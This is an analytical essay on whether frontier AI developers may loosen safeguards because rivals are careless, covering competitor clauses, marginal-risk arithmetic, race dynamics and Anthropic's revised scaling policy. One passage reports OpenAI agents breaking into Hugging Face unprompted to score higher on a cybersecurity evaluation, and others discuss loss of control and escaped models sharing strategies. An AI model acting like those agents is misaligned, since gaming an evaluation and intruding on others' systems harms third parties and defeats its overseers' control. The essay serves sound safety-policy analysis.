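# Differential safety standards for rival or adversarial AI developers: justifications and their limits

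## What it means to hold rival AI developers to different safety standards

A differential safety standard is a safety requirement whose strictness depends on who the developer is or on what its rivals do. The idea comes up in artificial intelligence because a few organisations are competing to build the most capable models, those models pose risks to people outside the competition, and measures that reduce the risks also slow down the developers that adopt them. A company that thinks its rivals are careless may want to relax its own rules, and a government that fears another country's AI programme may want to hold its own companies to looser standards.

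### What safeguards cost

A frontier developer is a company or state body that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. Few organisations can afford to do this. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and found that this cost had grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. In 2024 the United States produced 64.5% of the models the report counts as notable and China 24.2%, so the rivalry is between two states as well as between companies.

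Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model. They include filters that block harmful requests, protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief could use to run the model), testing, monitoring, and sometimes delay. Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy stating which safeguards they will have in place at each level of capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such a framework, eight of which name conditions for halting a model's development. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Elsewhere the promises are still mostly voluntary, so a company's safeguards depend heavily on what it thinks it owes when others promise less.

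OpenAI has given some of the clearest figures on the burden of safety measures. In the summer of 2026, after a security incident and early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have dangerous hacking ability, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also puts the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored, or about one extra chip for every five. The safety measures also reduced capability, because for a time the company's research clusters could not run frontier models on jobs that executed code or might reach the internet, which include much of the useful work.

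In November 2026, Anthropic, another leading American company, delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" for a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Anthropic has also warned prospective shareholders that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of how large these effects are. The six-week delay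 is better evidence because it actually happened.

How much six weeks matters depends on the lead, meaning the number of weeks or months by which one developer or country is ahead of the next in capability. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and about a quarter of a six-month one. Subtracting the full six weeks from the lead may overstate the loss, though. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind and argues that part of their speed comes from following American models closely, so a slower leader would slow them too.

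A safeguard that delays a developer gives its rivals time to get ahead. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers, so nobody wants to slow down first even if everyone agrees that slowing down would be safer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both defect than if both cooperate. If each developer lowers its safeguards because the others have lowered theirs, the result is a race to the bottom.

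In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) grants that the race to the bottom is real but says that when recruits choose Anthropic for a responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down why, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is an executive describing his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible enough to count against treating every safeguard as a pure loss.

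### Misuse and loss of control

Rival developers' actions affect two kinds of danger differently. Misuse is harm that people do with a model, such as when a criminal group has one write an attack on a hospital's computers. Loss of control is harm from a model that acts against its developers' intentions. Bengio and colleagues reserve that term for the extreme case in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Milder cases have already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that take actions through software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to attack anyone. Axios described the breach as an autonomous effort to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.

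Outsiders can misuse a model only once they have access to it, through a release or a theft, so the main safeguards against misuse are filters, account checks and secure storage of the weights. A model can escape its developers' control while they are still training or testing it, so withholding its release doesn't prevent this. The safeguards against loss of control at that stage are careful training, sealed test environments, and monitoring of what the model does inside the company.

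The bigger difference between misuse and loss of control is how much danger a second unsafe model adds. Someone who wants help with a weapon may need only one model, so if a rival already offers an unguarded one, a filter on yours may not stop them. A model that escapes control is a new source of danger however many others exist. An argument for relaxing safeguards can therefore seem reasonable when applied to weapons advice but be a bad argument about sealed test environments. The distinction isn't perfectly clean, since a person could deliberately instruct a model to evade control, but most of the arguments depend on it.

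### Three forms of differential standard

The form that developers have written into their own policies is loosening their safeguards because a rival's are weaker. A passage that allows this is called a competitor clause. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has one for the case in which another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found explicit or implicit references to competitors' models as a yardstick in at least six companies' frameworks.

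A government can also ask less of a side it trusts than of an adversary. A rival competes for the same lead or market, and an adversary is a rival that others expect to use its lead to harm or dominate them. For example, a law could require every model from an adversary state to pass a long security test before sale, but allow equally capable domestic models to be sold on the developer's word. Real proposals are usually less extreme. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls that restrict China's access to advanced chips, but he also wants binding rules for American companies. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favour extending the American lead over China because it would buy time to manage risks and give the United States more leverage in negotiations. Export controls are relevant here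 because they are imposed because of who the developer is, although they limit what the other side can build at all rather than set safety standards for it.

A stricter party can also offer rivals lighter duties to get them to join an agreement. Suppose several countries want a treaty that puts an outside inspector on every large training run, and the country furthest behind refuses because it expects inspections to keep it behind. The others might offer it two years without inspectors if it signs. The least trusted party may well get the lightest duties in such a deal, even if nobody thinks its models are any safer. The only argument for the offer is that a treaty with an exemption could be better than no treaty.

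### Three questions that people run together

Suppose a developer's model has a filter that blocks requests for help with pathogens. The filter annoys legitimate biologists and loses the developer some sales. A rival then releases an equally capable model without such a filter. Should the developer drop its own?

Holding rival developers to different safety standards could mean asking whether dropping a safeguard is in a developer's interest. Dropping it would probably win back some sales. But Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that a company that recognises a risk and later weakens its protection may find it harder to convince a court that the harm was unforeseeable.

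The effect of dropping the filter on total risk depends on whether would-be attackers know about the rival's model, whether they can switch to it easily, and how the developer uses the money and time it saves. If the developer puts the savings into better monitoring, total risk might even fall. The sales figures are not evidence about total risk.

Dropping the filter may be morally wrong. A developer may have promised its users or the public to keep it, and a promise can bind even when breaking it would do no measurable damage. Helping with a grave harm may also be wrong even if the harm would happen anyway. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The comparison is not quite fair, since one airline's crashes don't make another's precautions useless, whereas one unguarded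 model might come close to doing that to another model's filter. Still, it shows how strange the reasoning looks in an industry with settled rules.

Much public argument conflates the three. Rodriguez paraphrases OpenAI's competitor clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", which is about competitive pressure, but OpenAI's stated test is whether the change would meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Passing that test would not guarantee that a developer was acting rightly, and a developer could still make money despite failing it.

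### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total chance that a model causes serious harm, regardless of what others have built. Marginal risk is the harm a model adds to a stated baseline, so it depends heavily on which baseline is chosen. For its "High" threshold on biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with the help available from 2021 tools. Meta treats a model as critical only if a given catastrophe would not occur without that model. On Meta's measure, but not OpenAI's, a dangerous model can stop counting as critical because somebody else has released another one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers do not consistently state which kind of baseline they use.

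A very dangerous model can add little marginal risk if other developers' models are already very dangerous. Suppose other developers' models already carry a chance *q* of catastrophe, and a new model carries an independent chance *p*. The total becomes *q* + *p* − *pq*, so the new model's marginal risk is *p*(1 − *q*). If both chances are 1%, the new model adds 0.99 percentage points, nearly its whole absolute risk, and the total almost doubles. A case similar to one raised in the discussion of *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, has three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. Two of them already bring the total to 96%, so the third adds only 3.2 points, although its model is as dangerous as theirs.

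So if the dangers are independent, as loss of control roughly is if each model might escape by itself, "we add very little" is true only when the model is fairly safe or the existing risk is already very high. Misuse doesn't fit the formula because the same attacker may have access to both models. If either serves him equally well, the second adds no risk, even where the existing risk *q* is small.

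### Five positions and what divides them

Five positions on differential standards recur:

- A rival's weaker safeguards can make one's own pointless, because people bent on harm will use the unguarded model.
- Careful developers must keep up with careless ones, even at some cost in safeguards, because a developer that falls behind loses its influence over how others build AI (a concern that bears on Anthropic's 2026 change of policy).
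- A state that faces an adversary should set looser rules at home, because the adversary's victory would be worse than the added risk.
- Every developer should meet the same standard whatever its rivals do.
- A developer should promise restraint on condition that its rivals show restraint too.

Much of the disagreement is about four questions. Does it matter morally that someone else would do the same harm anyway? Does a rival's violation release a developer from its own duty, or only give it grounds for complaint? Does relaxing safeguards in a race lower total risk once rivals have reacted? Is the rival as careless, and as close behind, as those who want to relax safeguards say it is?

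## The case that a rival's weaker safeguards make one's own pointless

An attacker refused by the pathogen filter can switch to a rival's equally capable model that has no filter. Vaccine researchers and other biologists with legitimate questions lose an afternoon when the filter refuses them. On this argument, the filter burdens honest users heavily and prevents very little harm, so the developer should drop it and put the effort into something that works.

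The argument is strongest when the rival's model is open-weight, so anyone can download the weights and run it. Nobody can recall such a model once it is released. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid a model's safety training. They add that a professional team can strip the safeguards once and republish the model, and people who lack the skills to do this can then download it.

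A developer can make this argument in good faith. A filter that stops nobody protects nobody, whether a charity or a company runs it. The argument can hold even if some attackers wouldn't switch to the rival's model. If nine in ten would, the filter still prevents a tenth of the harm it would prevent if no other such model existed. That probably isn't enough to justify the inconvenience to users if the harm is phishing emails, but it could justify inconveniencing a great many biologists if the harm is a pandemic.

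### What the competitor clauses allow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, has the most detailed clause. It applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability, without comparable safeguards, in an area that OpenAI tracks (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement). OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area, on four conditions:

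- It has been able to "rigorously confirm" that this has happened.
- It assesses that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

The clause is looser than OpenAI's public summary suggests, because it covers systems that a rival has developed but not released. Attackers can't use such a system unless someone steals it. Under a separate passage, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also weighs the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. This requires only a review of rival models and any public evidence about their safeguards, with no rigorous confirmation or public notice. A rival's poorly safeguarded model could therefore lower OpenAI's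 standard without anyone invoking the clause. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it came out, but the separate passage deserves at least as much criticism.

Anthropic's exception was much narrower at first. Its 2023 policy, as Williams and colleagues recount, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with government. The exception in the version 2 policies, which ran from October 2024, was far broader. It applied if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models,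 and to press the US government to regulate. It also promised to keep its safeguards more conservative than the other developer's, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

Meta's first framework classed a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model could therefore lose that label if a rival had an equivalent one, so Meta needed no separate clause about competitors. Under a literal reading, neither of two equally dangerous models released on the same day would have been classed as critical.

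### Which clauses survive

OpenAI's clause still appears to be in force in December 2026. The company wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to satisfy Californian and European law, and that document doesn't mention rivals' safeguards where it describes how OpenAI decides whether to accept a risk. But it supplements the older *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks when it announced the new document. OpenAI promised in August to revise the *Preparedness Framework*, and no new version seems to have followed.

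The Anthropic and Meta texts are no longer in force. Anthropic replaced its version 2 policies with version 3 in 2026. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaces the earlier test with whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. This appears stricter, since several models can all contribute substantially to the same catastrophe. Meta still compares each new model with similar ones from other developers, but mainly to anticipate its risks and choose tests and safeguards.

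Google has narrowed its clause without dropping it. In February 2025 it warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, and it removed that line in September. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google treats the availability of similar models with few safeguards as a reason to think that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It includes this factor only in the test for misuse, not in the corresponding tests for misaligned models and for models that can speed up AI research. In every category, however, Google may accept a level of security for model weights that matches what similar models have. It doesn't specify whether that means the best-protected of those models or the worst.

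Outsiders can't easily tell whether any company has used its clause. OpenAI would have to announce it, and its August 2026 account of its safeguards reports no such change, only tighter safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company was also holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet its own safety standards. The other companies' silence is weaker evidence. Google's provision for rivals' models, for instance, doesn't require the company to announce that it has taken them into account.

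OpenAI might also struggle to meet its own first condition. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company has said it chose to pause training without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. A developer that doesn't know this can't rigorously confirm that a rival's safeguards are weaker.

### What a developer would have to know

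Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, break the judgement into three steps. A developer must establish that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully raise total risk. The company frameworks they studied don't explain how to establish any of these.

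Developers find it hard to measure even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections without having settled whether the model needed them. To assess a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published reports and press releases, which can exaggerate. Overestimating the rival is the dangerous mistake, because the company may then wrongly see the rival's model as a ready substitute for its own. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as a common measure of capability. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories, InfoCom reports. Direct testing is more promising, and OpenAI and Anthropic have collaborated on evaluating models.

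Safeguards are harder to observe than capabilities. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and a tester who only sees how a model responds may miss measures taken before its release. Williams and colleagues also expect companies to overrate their own protections and underrate their rivals', a bias that commercial pressure would reinforce.

Even a correct comparison leaves the third step. For misuse, Williams and colleagues list conditions under which lowering safeguards to the rival's level would leave total risk unchanged:

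- Attackers know about the rival's risky model. The authors call this questionable, since an attacker may just use the best-known model.
- Attackers can switch to it easily. This is also questionable, because some models are harder to set up and run.
- Having two risky models is no more useful to an attacker than having one. The authors think this unlikely, since models with different strengths can do more harm in combination.

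These doubts are strongest when the rival's model is closed. If it is open-weight, anyone can download it, measure what it can do and see how easily its safeguards can be removed. It is still uncertain how many attackers could run it. Tse and colleagues note that serving and modifying the largest open-weight models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect well-resourced groups to account for most of the misuse risk at the frontier. If so, a filter on an easy-to-use commercial model might still stop amateurs, who are presumably more numerous.

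### Substitutable and additive harm

An attacker may need only one unguarded model to cause harm, so a rival's unguarded model can substitute for a guarded one. Loss-of-control risks mostly add up across developers, so one developer's safeguards still reduce the total.

If five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe through loss of control, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 0.2%, the total falls by 1.7 percentage points, to 7.9%. The same improvement would have lowered the total by 1.8 points if that developer were the only one in the world, so having four rivals with weaker safeguards reduces the value of its own by less than a tenth.

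For misuse, suppose every attacker knows about five equally capable models and can use any of them. Attackers have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if at least one model is unguarded, and a 0.2% chance if all five are guarded.

| Developers with strong safeguards | Total loss-of-control risk | Total misuse risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 2.0% |
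| 4 | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Each careful developer reduces the risk of loss of control whatever the others do, but the risk of misuse falls only when all five are careful. Five developers acting together cut the misuse risk tenfold, which gives them a reason to seek an agreement. That reason is as good as the one the misuse column gives a developer to give up if it assumes the other four won't change. Google similarly writes that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry applies them.

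The assumption of independence exaggerates the difference between the columns. Developers train similar systems by similar methods, so the same hidden flaw could affect all of them. In the extreme case, either all five models escape control or none does. The total risk is then 2%, and one developer's improvement doesn't reduce it, because the other four still fail together. But extra models may also be more dangerous than the independent case implies. Williams and colleagues worry that several escaped models could amplify one another's behaviour, or exchange code and strategies. My example leaves out both shared flaws and these interactions, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

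The case for keeping one's own safeguards is clearer for ordinary accidents. Some models give bad medical advice or worsen a user's mental illness, and the number of people harmed depends on how many use such a model. If a company with ten million users drops its protections, it exposes ten million more people, even if a rival has already dropped its own.

Google's framework is mostly consistent with this distinction, because it treats rivals' weak deployment safeguards as relevant only to misuse. OpenAI's clause covers AI self-improvement on the same terms as biology and cybersecurity. Its second condition, on overall risk, should rule out most changes for self-improvement, but only if OpenAI assesses that risk correctly.

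### Fixed and moving baselines

The marginal-risk argument needs a baseline that changes with what rivals do. The Frontier Model Forum made the case for such baselines in a June 2025 report. It argues that a baseline fixed at one date, such as 2023, could handicap a developer whose rivals proceed with weaker safeguards, and that developers might not be able to sustain it without industry-wide or international standards. It also objects to a fixed baseline because threats change for reasons unrelated to AI.

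The last objection seems the strongest. How dangerous a piece of advice about a pathogen is depends partly on whether companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders properly, so a standard fixed in 2023 would become outdated if screening improved or lapsed. This is a reason to adjust safeguards as conditions change, including by making them stricter, but it doesn't show that the least careful competitor should set the standard.

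The Forum is partly defending its own members, who wrote the competitor clauses, but it is open about the drawbacks. It warns of "risk creep", in which many small increases add up, and of irresponsible developers who shift the baseline for everyone. As one compromise, it suggests that developers commit to being at least as strict as the current "ecosystem baseline" and share enough information about their safeguards to make that possible. How much this would achieve depends on whether the baseline means typical practice or the worst practice.

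European transport regulation has a principle that lets the baseline move but avoids this problem. Williams and colleagues describe it as a rule that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. An operator can't satisfy it by showing that a new railway is no worse than the most dangerous one on the continent. For AI, Williams and colleagues read the EU's code of practice as allowing a company to compare itself with open models when deciding how well to secure its weights, but find it unclear whether the company may compare itself with competitors on other safety measures.

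In November 2026, Tse and colleagues proposed applying the moving baseline to open-weight models. They wrote the proposal for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. Releases that exceed the capabilities of the best closed models would face the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring. Releases level with the frontier would face standardised evaluations. Those well below it would need only simplified evaluation and self-governance by industry and the open-source community. They argue that a model adds little risk if it only duplicates what is already cheap and accessible.

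That is sensible for a model whose dangerous abilities people can already download elsewhere. But the proposal measures distance from the closed frontier, and a closed model that refuses to help with pathogens doesn't give attackers that help, however capable it is. An open-weight model a year behind might be the first to provide it, yet still count as well below the frontier. For the argument to hold, the comparison must be with the most dangerous model whose safeguards attackers can already get around.

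Other parts of the framework limit the damage. Tse and colleagues want developers to test what an attacker could extract by modifying a model, to set lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, and to suspend any release that crosses red lines. They acknowledge that small increases in risk across successive releases can compound, and they recommend periodic reviews. They omit loss of control from their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release. That may be true, but a developer deciding whether to release another model at all also needs to know how much loss-of-control risk the model adds, open or closed.

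### The ratchet

Once one developer lowers its safeguards, its weaker model becomes part of the baseline for the next developer. Williams and colleagues describe a fast and a slow version of this. In the fast version, a single defector sets off a race to the bottom. In the slow version, each company makes changes too small to matter on their own, and nobody notices the total. Suppose five developers each add half a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe every three months. After a year the total has risen by about ten percentage points, though each step looked negligible to the company that took it. A developer can also split a change that would be too large into several smaller ones that are acceptable, unless the policy limits how fast risk may grow.

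OpenAI's fourth condition requires a developer to stay more protective than the rival it cites. This blocks the simplest spiral, in which two developers keep citing each other as a reason to lower their safeguards, because only one of them can be the more protective. Both could still believe they are, though, and the biases that Williams and colleagues describe would encourage that belief. The condition also lets a developer lower its safeguards almost to the level of the least protective company at the frontier, which may have no safety framework at all.

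Critics also object that there are too few frontier developers, perhaps three to ten depending on the definition, for each one's contribution to the risk to be marginal. If their risks are similar, small and additive, each accounts for between a third and a tenth of the total, and even a tenth of an unacceptable risk is rarely acceptable. In the illustration above, each of the five careless developers adds about 1.8 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. The objection is weaker where the total risk is already very high, because a catastrophe would then probably happen without any one developer's contribution.

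Substitutable harm needs a different answer, because each developer's marginal contribution to it really can be zero. Williams and colleagues compare it with the case of a worker who has been employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can truthfully argue that the worker would have become ill even without exposure at its mine, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. This doesn't settle whether the companies are also morally responsible, but it illustrates why a legal system might not let each wrongdoer escape liability by blaming the others.

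The comparison doesn't show that marginal reasoning is always wrong. Williams and colleagues mention biological research, where people may think that one more laboratory working with a virus adds fairly little risk if several already hold it. But those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight, and an overseer can monitor the total risk in a way that no single laboratory can. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, mostly judge their own marginal risk.

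Public notice is the easiest of several remedies that defenders of competitor clauses can offer. It gives governments, customers and rivals a chance to challenge a company's reasoning. But it doesn't reduce the risk by itself, and other developers can learn from it that the standard has dropped. It also works only if companies can't reach the same result without giving notice, such as through OpenAI's ordinary review of safeguards.

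A fixed historical baseline stops a model from seeming harmless just because other models have caught up with it. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's version 2 policies used a 2023 baseline in a similar way. But both companies used the fixed date to decide whether a model was dangerous, and still let rivals' conduct affect how strong its safeguards had to be. To prevent developers from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to one another, the fixed baseline would have to apply to the safeguards too.

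A limit on total risk would address accumulated risk directly, and it would reverse the logic of the clauses. If the limit were 5%, four developers at 2% each would already exceed it, with a combined risk of 7.8%. The fifth could add no risk until the others improved, so their carelessness would be a reason for the fifth to be stricter. But someone would have to measure the total and divide up the allowance, and Williams and colleagues point out that absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context.

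## The case that careful developers must keep up

Sealed test environments and better alignment training lower the chance that a developer loses control of its own model, so they are useful even if its rivals adopt no safeguards. But a developer that stops training until these safeguards are ready may let a less careful rival take the lead. According to this argument, a careful developer should stay near the frontier even if it thinks its safeguards fall short.

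The argument has five steps:

1. The total risk from AI depends on what all frontier developers do.
2. If a careful developer stops until its safeguards are adequate, the others carry on, and the least careful of them set the pace.
3. The developer that stopped loses its ability to do useful safety research and its influence over rivals and governments.
4. Those losses can raise total risk by more than the safeguards would have lowered it.
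5. A careful developer should therefore not bind itself in advance to stop alone.

The argument covers only safeguards that cause serious delay. A filter that uses a little computing power and inconveniences some biologists won't make a developer lose its place at the frontier. The conclusion is also about what a developer should promise, so a developer could accept all five steps and still decide to stop alone when the time came.

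Whether the losses outweigh the gains depends partly on how much safer the careful developer is, but the claims about research and influence can be examined separately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology, because models were then too weak to deceive or cheat in any significant way. That is a good reason for safety researchers to want capable models. But he also calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight, which suggests that a company that stopped today would have plenty to study for a while.

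Amodei accepts in his November essay that a company behind the leader can still set an example, though with less force, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If he is right, a developer loses influence gradually as it falls behind, and staying in front gives it more influence but also speeds up the race.

In the summer of 2022, when Anthropic had about 50 employees, it finished training its first Claude chatbot but kept testing it instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* recounts that the race Amodei had wanted to avoid began anyway, and that his decision probably cost the company billions of dollars. This supports the claim that rivals won't wait, but it fits less well with the claim about influence. Many people in AI safety saw the decision as a sign that Anthropic put safety above money, and by March 2024 the company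 had, by some measures, the most capable public model. Catching up may be harder now that frontier models cost much more to train.

### What Anthropic dropped

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its safeguards were not adequate for its models' capabilities. It removed that commitment in version 3, in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, does not restore it.

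Anthropic's explanation closely follows the five steps. Its earlier policy aimed to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that society should care about the combined risk from all developers. It says that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer study safety or work for the public's benefit. Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for, so it dropped the commitment because of a forecast.

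The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), such as filters, access controls and security measures. The second includes security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing model weights, which the previous policy had required of Anthropic itself at higher capability levels. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start from strict future safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

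In exchange, Anthropic promised more disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on the overall danger from its models, including some used only internally. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for its safety work, but the company says they are not hard commitments. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the update at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because of these documents. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

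In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons for the change besides competition. It said that capability thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Some of the safeguards implied by the old policy may also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

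Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, adds that the old policy put staff under pressure to find that a model hadn't crossed a high threshold, because finding that it had might force the company to stop for years.

These problems would exist even if Anthropic had no competitors. Unclear thresholds are a reason to write clearer ones, and bad incentives are a reason to have someone outside the company judge whether a model has crossed them, but neither problem justifies making Anthropic's safeguards depend on its rivals'. The competitive argument is stronger when a safeguard is impossible to achieve, because a promise to stop until it is in place could mean stopping indefinitely.

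### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic still makes some promises to delay, listed in Appendix A of its policy. The main ones apply to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has sped up dramatically, to roughly twice the earlier rate, for reasons that probably include the automation of AI research.

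Anthropic may be close to meeting that second test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR thought much of the gain came from AI assistance. But Anthropic's threshold concerns overall capabilities, and AI probably helps most with well-specified tasks, so METR's estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has reached it.

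The appendix sets out three scenarios. The last row of the table shows the case that they leave out.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction in risk, and delay if necessary |
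| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close, and at least one competitor is careless | No commitment to delay |

The omission follows from the argument, because Anthropic thinks stopping alone would do harm in a close race with a careless rival. A promise would also matter most to outsiders in that situation, since the company would be under the most pressure to cut corners.

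Anthropic's first commitment, to use its lead for safety work, also expires once a rival has caught up enough that the lead is no longer significant. If Anthropic were three months ahead and its safety work needed five, the policy would allow it to resume before the work was finished.

The second commitment is difficult to trigger because Anthropic needs strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If it had an independent 80% chance of getting such evidence about each of five rivals, it would have evidence about all five only about 33% of the time. One secretive company could release Anthropic from the commitment even if that company's safeguards were excellent. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. Karnofsky describes the appendix as a signal of intentions more than a solution to the coordination problem.

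In April 2026, version 3.1 of the policy added a passage on cases where the appendix doesn't require a pause. Under the current wording, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in those cases to make its models safer. The company called this mostly a clarification, which seems right, because a promise to consider pausing still leaves the decision to Anthropic.

Anthropic has procedural duties in a close race. If it decides to go ahead partly because its rivals' models are dangerous too, its Risk Report must compare its capabilities and safeguards with theirs, explain the benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to encourage regulation. If that reasoning is a major factor in the decision, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use a careless rival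 as an excuse without examining the reasoning, but they don't set a level of risk at which it must stop.

### The race to the top

Staying at the frontier is supposed to let a careful developer improve other developers' safety practices. Anthropic calls this a race to the top. It publishes safety methods that other companies can copy, and it hopes that customers and recruits will prefer a company with good practices, so that rivals have to adopt those practices too. Amodei says explicitly that he does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

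Anthropic offers its own policy as evidence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and some companies introduced filters like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish such frameworks.

It is hard to tell how much of this was Anthropic's doing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Governments had brought those companies together and asked them for a public promise, so commercial competition wasn't the only pressure. Anthropic may still have made a real contribution by showing what such a framework could look like.

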